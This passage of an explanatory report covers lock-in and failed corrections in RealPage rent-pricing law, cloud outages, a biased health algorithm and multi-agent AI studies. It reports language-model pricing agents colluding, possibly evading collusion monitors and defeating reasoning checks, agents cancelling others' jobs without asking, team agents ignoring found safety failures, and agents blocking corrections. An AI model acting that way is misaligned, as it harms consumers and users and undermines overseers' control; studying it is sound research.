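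In 2019 the gap between the two markups averaged $25 a month per flat. RealPage's software covered about 4.2 million flats, so the total was roughly $1.26 billion a year. The paper's total is $1.5 billion, which is more than its monthly figure implies. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost at $70 a month, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by a housing campaign group. Calder-Wang and Kim's figure rises to $53 if RealPage eventually coordinated the users of both programs. Their test for 2018 and 2019 did not establish whether it had begun to do so.

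These sums are the difference between two models, so they are reliable only if the models of demand and cost are roughly right. Calder-Wang and Kim never saw the algorithm, and they say they can't explain how the coordination arises or judge whether it is legal. There may also be a more innocent explanation, because pooled data can change prices even when every landlord acts alone. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) make this point in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, and propose a way to distinguish this effect from coordination.

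### What the law has done so far

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Clark and Ershov explain that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not break any competition statute in most countries, even if the programs end up keeping prices high. A shared vendor is easier to sue because it has contracts with competing firms and receives their data.

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022, alleging that the software let landlords collude. The court chose to judge the alleged scheme under the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits, rather than as ordinary price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons, including that the landlords had joined at different times, had not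 communicated directly, and had not handed over their pricing completely. The court also saw no mechanism for enforcing the scheme. Enforcement would matter in the example above, where each seller earns more by ignoring the advice if the other follows it.

The renters' case ended without a trial. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court approved the settlements in October 2026.

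The US Justice Department sued RealPage separately in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing under the settlement, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. A federal judge approved it in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). So neither case produced a finding that the software raised rents.

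The federal settlement mainly restricts information. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* sets out the terms:

- When it calculates a rent, the software may not use competitors' confidential data.
- RealPage may train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
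- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing users.

The Justice Department says RealPage is also not allowed to survey landlords for confidential data by phone or email. A monitor will oversee the company for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025).

Critics think these limits don't address the main problem. One told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. The example of the two sellers supports this, because a vendor that knew the demand formula could recommend 50 without confidential data. The ban on features that align prices may help prevent such recommendations, depending on how strictly the monitor applies it. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, so they can't show whether the settlement has lowered rents.

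Some states are still pursuing the matter. In July 2026 a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and injunctions but not damages for residents, as Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports. The District also has its own case, but a judge cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. One landlord, LivCor, settled with nine other states for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

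California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 applies to every industry. It forbids using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it forbids coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The definition covers methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data, confidential or not. New York's law covers only housing and bars landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners. Neither law clearly applies to two petrol stations whose separate programs have learned not to undercut each other. A California lawsuit from June 2026 concerns petrol pricing, but its claims are allegations, and the German results are not evidence about the companies involved.

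### Remedies tested on language models

Researchers can use simulated markets to test remedies that no court has ordered. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. The firms could make several goods, so they could collude by dividing the goods between them. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes, using pairs of language models, some from the same company and some from different companies.

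One regime had no rules against collusion, another put a written ban in the agents' instructions, and the third had published rules with penalties and ways to return to good standing. In the third, one program checked the market's results for signs of coordination, and another applied and logged the penalties. The agents still chose their own quantities. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without rules (45 runs) but only 5.6 percent of those with enforced rules (5 runs). The average on the team's graded scale of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8, a drop of 1.28 standard deviations. The written ban alone made no reliable difference.

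That effect is large, but it may partly reflect what the team chose to measure. Both the penalties and the collusion score depended on visible market results, such as how far each firm specialised. Agents could in principle learn to avoid those signs and still keep prices high another way.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested other remedies in Fish and colleagues' two-seller pricing market, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as both sellers. When the instructions warned against undermining profitability, prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs before any remedy, but above the monopoly level in only about 5 percent. With the reminder that lower prices sell more, prices ended above the competitive level in 29 percent of runs.

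A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Garra then deducted expected damages from the sellers' profits. This brought prices close to the competitive level when sellers had the profitability instructions, and prices no longer differed significantly between the two sets of instructions. The strongest remedy was adding a third seller that set its prices at random, which pushed prices below the competitive level for such a market under both sets of instructions. Garra calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single model.

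Unlike a fixed fine, damages grow with the overcharge. Suppose the two sellers in the earlier example collude and have a 10 percent chance of paying three times the overcharge. On average, they lose 30 percent of the overcharge, and their most profitable joint price falls from 50 to about 43. If the chance is one in three, they expect to lose the whole overcharge and do best at the competitive price of 33.33. If the chance of detection doesn't depend on the price, a fixed fine leaves 50 as the best price for sellers who continue to collude, though a large enough fine can make them stop.

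Reading the agents' written reasoning has not been a sufficient safeguard. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models, and the model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

### Agents, incentives or information?

| Remedy | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written ban (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | The agents' instructions | No reliable improvement |
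| Warning (Garra) | The agents' instructions | Lower prices, some still too high |
| Published rules with penalties (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Incentives | Severe collusion down from 50 to 5.6 percent |
| Expected damages (Garra) | Incentives | Close to the competitive price |
| Random third seller (Garra) | Who competes, and so what pays | Below the competitive price |
| RealPage settlement | Mainly information | Effect on rents unknown |

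The remedies that worked best in simulations changed what was profitable without changing the agents. Instructions can also work. Garra's reminder about sales kept the average price below the competitive level without any penalty. But the seller writes the instructions and has little reason to keep a sentence that lowers its profits. An outside authority can impose damages regardless of the instructions.

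To set those damages, the authority has to know what the competitive price would have been. Garra could calculate it exactly from the simulation's demand formula. For American rents, Calder-Wang and Kim needed years of data and a model of renters' choices to estimate the overcharge, and the White House estimate was almost three times theirs. If the authority sets the benchmark too high, it will tolerate an overcharge, and if the benchmark is too low, it will penalise landlords for covering their costs. The benchmark is also a target that can go out of date when costs change.

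Restricting information avoids the need for such an estimate and suits a vendor that pools its clients' confidential data. It is harder to apply to German petrol stations. Their programs can detect a rival's price cut within minutes from public reports, but drivers also use those reports to find the cheapest fuel.

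## What has gone wrong in allocation systems run by software and AI?

Like prices, software can decide who gets what. It allocates computing capacity, medical care and places in a queue, and some of these systems have failed much like the green lake or the badly set thermostat. The evidence varies in strength. Cloud companies have recorded cases of lock-in on their live services, and researchers found a badly chosen target in a working health-care program. The evidence that groups of AI agents fail this way comes from simulations. The idea that people and chatbots could lock each other into false beliefs rests mainly on a mathematical model.

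### Lock-in in the cloud

Engineers call a computer system's lock-in a metastable failure. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea to explain outages that look very different. A trigger, such as a sudden rush of requests, overloads the system. A positive feedback inside the system, called a sustaining effect, then keeps it overloaded. This is hysteresis, as in the lake.

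The best-known sustaining effect is the retry storm, in which resent requests keep a server overloaded, as with the server that could answer 100 requests a second. Most programs resend a request if no answer arrives within a set time, the timeout, which helps when a single message gets lost. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a retry storm that starts with a loss of capacity instead of a rush of requests. A service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task slows it to 600, and programs soon send every request twice, raising the load to 1,400. When the task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400.

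The service is busy the whole time. It still answers 1,000 requests a second, but the answers come too late to prevent the retries. If L is the number of new requests a second, C the capacity and r the number of retries for each failed request, the service stays stuck as long as

L × (1 + r) > C

With a capacity of 1,000 and 700 new requests a second, the number of retries makes a large difference:

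| Retries per failed request | Total load once every attempt fails | The queue shrinks if new requests fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,100 | 333 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 250 |

The service recovers by itself if there are no retries. With three retries, it can run normally at almost 1,000 new requests a second, but once stuck, it recovers only if that rate falls below 250.

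*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic simulation that behaves similarly. Its server answers 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. After 200 seconds at 20 requests a second, the load returned to 9.5, but the queue was still full ten minutes later. Cutting new requests to 8 a second let it drain quickly. This cut was much smaller than the table would suggest, probably because the full queue held only about 100 requests. The wait was then about ten seconds, barely over the timeout, so some answers still arrived in time.

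Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and found 21. They added one from Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported ones. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45 percent, and load spikes played a part in about 35 percent. Most of the outages lasted hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over half of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests.

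At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable failures. But outage reports often lack detail, and the researchers marked some of their cases as only plausible. Companies also publish reports mainly about serious outages, so the survey can't show how common metastable failures are among all failures.

Operators often accept the risk because it saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, deals with 90 percent of requests, the service can handle 3,000 with the same database. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can bear. Until then, the daily figures show no problem.

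### Working parts, failing whole

The parts of such a system can all work as intended. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, give each part a number that measures how far it is from a good state. For a server, this could be how many more requests are waiting than it can answer in one step. A part's actions never increase its own number but can increase another part's. A "metastable fault" is a circle of parts in which each one can push the next away from its good state or keep it from returning.

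In a retry storm, the circle has two parts. The client resends unanswered requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order, so it wastes time on old retries while the client waits for answers to new requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a metastable failure can't happen without such a circle. But the circle doesn't always cause a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the parts act.

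In one example, the server can answer 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, which leaves room for 5 more. The client resends each unanswered request every four steps, so 20 overdue requests produce 5 retries per step and use up the spare capacity. Either of two changes can avoid this failure without a bigger server or fewer customers. The server can keep retries in a separate queue and answer new requests first, or the client can wait longer before each further retry.

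They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform, where a program called the cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent a regular signal, and if the signal stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another. After some servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they failed to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep almost at once, but their replacements took longer to wake. By the time the replacements were running, they were overloaded too and failed to send their signals. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed machines had recovered.

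The manager's setpoint was right throughout the incident, so lock-in doesn't require an outdated setpoint. The manager failed because it treated busy servers as dead and because servers went to sleep faster than they woke. The researchers designed a new manager that waits for replacement servers to wake before it puts the old ones to sleep. They proved that their model of the new manager recovers, but they don't report using the manager itself on the platform.

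### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, which affected the company's data centres in northern Virginia for more than 14 hours, only partly fits the pattern. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a program that updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Several copies of this program run at once. One copy checked that its plan was the newest, but was then delayed so long that the check went out of date, and it overwrote a newer plan with its old one. A second copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed all the addresses. DynamoDB was unreachable until engineers restored the addresses about two and a half hours later.

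In this part of the outage, the service stayed down because the records were damaged and the automation couldn't repair them. That didn't require a feedback loop, so it wasn't a metastable failure in the usual sense.

The trouble that followed in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, fits much better. A manager program holds a "lease" on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the manager tried to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so it made no progress even though the original problem was gone. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the manager's machines, and by 5:28 a.m. it had all its leases back.

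AWS calls this "congestive collapse". *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, defines a metastable failure as a "self-sustaining congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for recovering from this state, so they tried several other steps before the restarts.

A third problem arose in AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines and regularly check whether each machine is healthy. Some new machines didn't yet have a working network connection, so they failed one check and passed the next. The system kept removing capacity and putting it back, which overloaded the checking system and led it to remove more. Engineers broke the loop at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic removal. This problem is harder to classify because the network delays that started it lasted until 10:36 a.m., so there is no way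 to know whether the loop would have continued without them.

These are failures of conventional automation. They show that lock-in happens in live allocation systems, but not whether AI makes it more or less likely.

### Care for the most expensive patients

The cloud systems had sensible targets but couldn't get back to them. A widely used American health-care program predicted its target well, but the target was wrong. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Hospitals used the program to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care and, at the hospital in the study, automatically put forward the top 3 percent.

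Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the predictions looked fair. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3 percent, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients in the top group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

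The study shows a large gap between the target and its purpose, but it doesn't show drift, because cost was probably a poor measure of need from the start. The gap could widen over time, since a patient who gets less care this year also costs less, which could lower next year's score, but the study did not test this.

The researchers told the company that made the program, and the company found the same bias when it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Together they then tried a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. This reduced the bias by 84 percent, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score. The test used existing records, so it doesn't show how many hospitals changed whom they helped, but it does show that the problem was fairly easy to fix once someone compared the scores with illness instead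 of cost. More accurate cost predictions would not have revealed the bias.

### AI agents that share a resource

Companies now use AI agents to reserve computing capacity, write software and make bookings, so the agents increasingly have to share resources. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested what agents do when the information they share is out of date. Sixteen agents each had four rounds to finish one job, which they could send to server A or server B. Server B could take two jobs a round. Server A was down for two rounds, then could take six jobs a round. The status report ran two rounds late, so it showed A as down until the end.

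In one version, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 61 percent of the jobs missed their deadline. After the researchers added 69 words to the instructions to explain that A might recover, the figure fell to 7 percent. In a more controlled test with two models, agents without this explanation never tried A in 1,152 decisions. The idle period was short because the report would have caught up two rounds later. If the report had changed only when somebody tried A, agents would have stayed away indefinitely.

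In another test, agents that knew A was working overloaded it. Nine jobs remained, and the two servers could together finish eight. When told that A had just completed a job, agents running on four of the five models sent nearly all nine jobs there. Server A finished six and B stood idle. With GPT-6.1 Sol, giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the average number of jobs finished from 6 to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered it to 5.12. Copies of one model with the same information tend to make the same choice, and a small difference between them can be enough to make their choices vary.

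Agents that work for different people do worse still. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. It covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, with up to five models. In one setting, researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units in which companies measure language model use. In the others, programmers tried to get their code into a release before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed a shared order or booking.

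The table gives results for two Claude models, in teams whose agents could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
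| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the shared orders and bookings, the single agent met one person's specific request about twice as often as the team did.

The reasons differed between settings. With the token budget, many agents never acted. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the shared orders, someone usually sent the request to the agent responsible for ordering, but that agent often placed the order before the message arrived.

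Different remedies also worked in different cases. A lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped with the token budget. In the shared orders, letting only a lead agent check out did no better than rerunning failed attempts. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages made 73 percent of Opus 5's failed attempts succeed, compared with 45.5 percent when they were rerun unchanged. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's.

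A higher score for the group isn't always better for its members. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, and runs in which this happened usually scored higher. The single agent also had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests, which people who use separate agents may not want to share. Each run covered only one task or a short period, so the experiment shows poor coordination but can't show whether it would lead to drift or lock-in over months.

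### When nobody checks the whole

Agents can also fail when they all work towards the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Because 28 patients had sepsis, meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

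In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A test of one agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave.

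Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, so they found fewer of its failures. When they found one, they more often ignored it or passed it on. On average across the models, working alone raised the share of cases caught by about 24 percentage points. Among runs with the same record of testing, discovery and attempted repair, that advantage fell to about 4 points.

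The apparent link could be overstated because the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew how each run had ended, though it had to quote evidence for each label. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the agents were Claude models. The study also takes the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the standard, which a hospital might not share.

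Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one coder to be responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. Without such a person or agent, every coder can finish its own part correctly and the complete program can still send sick patients home.

### Beliefs that come back as evidence

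People need accurate beliefs to notice that a target is wrong, and they increasingly get information from language models, which in turn learn from people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model of this loop. One language model and N − 1 users each take repeated measurements to estimate the same unknown quantity. The language model also learns each user's belief and gives it a weight of λ₁, while the users learn the language model's belief and give it a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

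The problem is that users treat the language model as an independent source, although part of what they hear from it came from them. They end up counting their own evidence again. The group settles on a false value, with probability one, if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

On each round trip, the language model adds up N − 1 beliefs with weight λ₁, and every user takes the sum back with weight λ₂, so the recycled confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, this factor is about 4. The recycled confidence then grows about fourfold on every trip, while new measurements add only a fixed amount, so the errors in the early measurements soon outweigh everything learned later. If both weights are 0.05, the factor is about 0.25, the recycled confidence fades, and everyone converges on the truth.

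With a hundred users, weights above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. A value counts as "false" if it isn't exactly right, and the theorem doesn't specify how far off it will be. In the model, users also never talk to each other and never allow for the repetition. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and other sources of information pull the other way, but they leave open which force is stronger.

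They also ran simulations with 100 agents based on GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents' opinions moved to an extreme on all four topics tested, but the researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority that advised them. The evidence from real users is mixed. In 837,989 ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Variety tended to drop when a new version of the model replaced an old one. Six analyses of the heaviest users all gave results in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why the drops occur. They measured the variety of the messages and did not test whether users held false beliefs or ignored evidence against them.

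## How can a system undo a correction without meaning to?

When somebody notices that a target is wrong and steps in, the correction may not last. The lodger who opened a window to cool the room found it back at 20 degrees a few periods later, although a thermostat has no motives. People can also cancel a correction, because it took something from them or because they have come to rely on the old state. An agent that can plan might block a correction because the change would defeat its goal. These cases can look alike from outside, but a remedy that works for one can fail or backfire in another.

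### Why the loop treats a correction as a draught

Suppose the occupants of the heated room now need 17 degrees, but the setpoint is still 20. An overseer could cool the room by 3 degrees with outside air, or turn the dial to 17. As before, the controller changes the heating each period by half the error.

| Period | Room, overseer cools it by 3 | Heating | Room, overseer turns the dial to 17 | Heating |
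|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 19.25 | 22.25 | 17.75 | 17.75 |
| 3 | 19.63 | 22.63 | 17.38 | 17.38 |
| In the long run | 20 | 23 | 17 | 17 |

After one period both rooms are at 18.5 degrees, so an overseer who stopped watching then would think the two methods equally good.

A little algebra shows why the cooling fails. Let T be the room temperature, H the heating, D the overseer's push (here −3), S the setpoint and k the share of the error that the controller corrects (here one half). Then

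T = H + D

new H = H + k(S − T)

If the push stays constant, the new temperature is the new H plus the same D, which comes to T + k(S − T). Subtracting that from S gives

new error = (1 − k) × old error

D has dropped out, so the push determines only the size of the first error, which then halves every period. The error shrinks to zero for any k between 0 and 2, and the heating ends at S − D, which is 23. A push of 10 degrees would disappear as completely as a push of 3, provided the boiler was strong enough. The equations have no term for who pushed or why, so a broken window and a deliberate correction have the same effect. Changing S works because S is the value the room returns to.

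The weaker proportional rule from the start of the report would have let the room settle at 18, so two of the overseer's three degrees of cooling would have remained. With integral action, the overseer can hold the room at 17 only by adding another 1.5 degrees of cooling every period, while the heating rises by the same amount.

The overseer could also distort the thermometer's reading. The textbook chapter *PID Control* points out that a measurement error affects the process in the same way as the setpoint does. If a lamp makes the thermometer read 3 degrees too high, a room set to 20 settles at 17. But the records will show 20, and anyone who later turns the dial to 17 will get 14.

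### Integral windup

So far the boiler has been strong enough to cancel the push. Now suppose it can deliver at most 21 degrees of heating, and the overseer cools the room by 3 degrees for ten periods, then stops.

| Periods since the push began | Push | Heating the controller calls for | Heating delivered | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 1 | on | 21.5 | 21 | 18 |
| 2 | on | 22.5 | 21 | 18 |
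| 9 | on | 29.5 | 21 | 18 |
| 10 | off | 30.5 | 21 | 21 |
| 11 | off | 30 | 21 | 21 |
| 29 | off | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 30 | off | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

While the push lasts, the room is stuck at 18 and the error at 2, so the controller adds 1 to its command every period. When the push ends, the command is at 30.5. The room is now 1 degree too warm even by the old setpoint, but this lowers the command by only half a degree per period. The command takes nineteen periods to fall to 21, and the room doesn't start to cool until then. Engineers call this integral windup. In this room, a correction that lasts n periods causes a rebound of 2n − 1 periods.

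Windup can also hide the effect of the right correction. Suppose the overseer stops cooling the room and turns the dial to 17 at the same time. The command then falls by 2 each period, but the room stays at 21 until the fifth period. Someone who gave up after four periods would conclude that the dial didn't work. *PID Control* shows the same kind of delay in a simulation where the setpoint drops while the controller is at its limit.

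The standard remedies stop the running sum from growing when it can have no effect:

- Conditional integration stops adding up errors when doing so would only drive the command further past the limit.
- Back-calculation compares the command with what the equipment actually delivers, and pulls the sum back towards the limit.
- Incremental algorithms calculate only the change in the command, and stop adding changes once the equipment can go no further.

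If the command in the example stops at 21, the room is at 21 when the push ends, 20.5 one period later and 20.25 the period after that. The rebound almost disappears, but the controller still cancels as much of the correction as the boiler allows. According to *PID Control*, manufacturers of older analog controllers knew about windup and often kept their remedies as trade secrets. Engineers rediscovered the problem when computers replaced those controllers.

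A person who takes over part of a layered system can cause windup in another part. If an operator switches a lower controller to manual, the controller above it may keep accumulating an error it can no longer influence. When the operator hands control back, the upper controller acts on all of the accumulated error. A tracking signal, a form of back-calculation, can prevent this by making the upper controller's output follow what is happening at the lower level.

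An allocation system can wind up in the same way if it carries shortfalls forward. Suppose a program books 100 operations a week, and a regulator worried about exhausted staff limits it to 80 for ten weeks. When the limit ends, the program is 200 operations behind. If the hospital can manage 110 a week, the program books 110 for the next twenty weeks, and the staff are busier than before the limit. In a thermostat, deleting the accumulated error would solve the problem, but this backlog consists of patients, so someone has to decide how quickly the hospital should catch up.

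### Policy resistance

Resistance can also come from several parties with different targets. Suppose the overseer leaves the heater's setpoint at 20 and installs a cooler with its own thermostat, set to 17. Every period, each machine changes its output by half the difference between the room temperature and its setpoint. The room settles at 18.5, which is 1.5 degrees from both setpoints, so both machines increase their output by 0.75 every period. Twenty periods later, heating has risen from 20 to 35 and cooling from 1.5 to 16.5, but the room is still at 18.5. If someone then switches off the cooler, the room jumps to 35.

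In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows calls this trap policy resistance, and her example is a city's supply of illegal drugs. When the police cut imports, street prices rise. Addicts commit more crimes to pay for drugs, and suppliers spend their higher profits on planes and boats to evade the patrols. The supply returns to about its earlier level, and everyone works harder to keep it there. Each party is only protecting its own result, as the pricing programs were when they punished a rival's price cut.

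Meadows gives the example of Romania, where the government banned abortion for women under 45 in the 1960s to raise the birth rate. Births rose sharply at first, then fell back nearly to the old level, mostly because women had dangerous illegal abortions. By her account, deaths among mothers tripled, and families left many unwanted children in orphanages. The government kept the ban until it was overthrown, and its successors repealed the ban before any other law.

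Romania also shows that a system is sometimes right to undo a correction, since a system that accepted every correction would accept bad ones too. The target birth rate was the government's own, and the families who resisted it were protecting themselves.

Meadows argues that the way out is to stop pushing and look for a goal the parties share. Hungary was also worried about its birth rate, found that cramped housing was one reason for small families, and rewarded larger families with more living space. This worked only partly, because housing was not the only reason, but it avoided Romania's disaster. In the 1930s Sweden stopped aiming for a particular family size and tried instead to ensure that every child was wanted and well cared for, a goal that parents shared. Its policy included free contraception and abortion, even though the birth rate was falling.

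These cases show how easing off can work, but not how often it does. Easing off helps when much of the resistance is a reaction to the pressure itself, as with the two thermostats. It helps less when one party would do harm anyway. For example, if a competition authority stopped enforcing the law, cartels would have no reason to lower their prices.

A correction can fail even if nobody opposes it. Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who pioneered computer models of social systems, used one to test four common programs for helping poor city districts: job creation, training, financial aid and cheap housing. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) reported that each program did nothing or made things worse in the model. The model assumes that people move to wherever life is better for them. New cheap housing makes a district more attractive, so poor people move in until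 the shortage of jobs cancels the advantage and the standard of living returns to roughly its old level.

Forrester concluded that social systems resist most policies but have a few sensitive points where a change lasts. In the heated room, the sensitive point is the dial. In his city model it was cheap housing, and he argued that depressed districts needed less of it, to make room for employers. That advice depends heavily on the model, which he built from assumptions about how cities work instead of fitting it to statistics. Measuring only conditions in the district can also miss part of the benefit of cheap housing, because some of it may go to people who moved there from somewhere worse.

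### People who depend on the old state

A policy can create its own defenders. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, describes how foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm in the 1950s and 1960s. The spraying kept trees alive and saved the pulp and paper industry in the short term, which encouraged companies to expand their mills. Meanwhile, a moderate infestation persisted, and the partly protected foliage became more uniform over large areas. This put the forest at risk of a worse outbreak than anyone had seen, so it needed ever more vigilance and control.

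Salmon hatcheries on the west coast of North America had a similar effect. They made catches larger and more predictable, and people invested in more fishing. The extra fishing wiped out some of the less productive wild stocks, which left the industry dependent on a few hatchery stocks.

Success of this kind makes a policy harder to end. Suppose that stopping the spraying in its first year would close one mill with 200 workers. After ten years of steady supply there are five such mills, and stopping would eliminate 1,000 jobs. The case for continuing is now stronger, even though the spraying works no better than it did.

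The agency in charge also changes. Holling reviewed 23 managed ecosystems in a 1995 passage reproduced in Solving for Pattern's *Buzz Holling on target-based management* (2012). In each, the agency had moved from its original social and ecological aims to doing its own work cheaply and efficiently, such as spraying insects, fighting fires or releasing hatchery fish. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, add that such agencies cut research and monitoring, while the public comes to depend on control and demands more of it. The agency that should run the slow loop therefore loses the information it needs to do so, while pressure to leave the target alone grows.

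*The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox, 2016) combines this argument with similar ones by James Scott and James Acheson, who had studied centralised planning and failures of resource management. Cox's version has no equations, but it is formal in that it names each element and joins the elements with 21 numbered arrows, so that researchers can check them one at a time. Cox offers it for others to test.

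The last of those arrows represents lock-in, in which managers treat each new symptom with another technical fix. In an example Cox takes from Scott, German foresters had planted forests with a single species of conifer, and the birds, ants and spiders that depended on a mixed forest disappeared. The foresters put up nest boxes to replace the hollow trees, raised ant colonies that schoolchildren looked after, and brought back several kinds of spider. They did not change the single-species planting that had caused the losses.

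Cox warns against concluding that central control is the problem and that smaller, independent units would be easier to correct. Local communities also choose quick technical fixes over deeper changes, and private companies simplify and control in much the same way as governments. With no control at all, users may exhaust the resource. Pursuing a narrow target can also protect things outside it, as when the effort to save one endangered species preserves its whole habitat.

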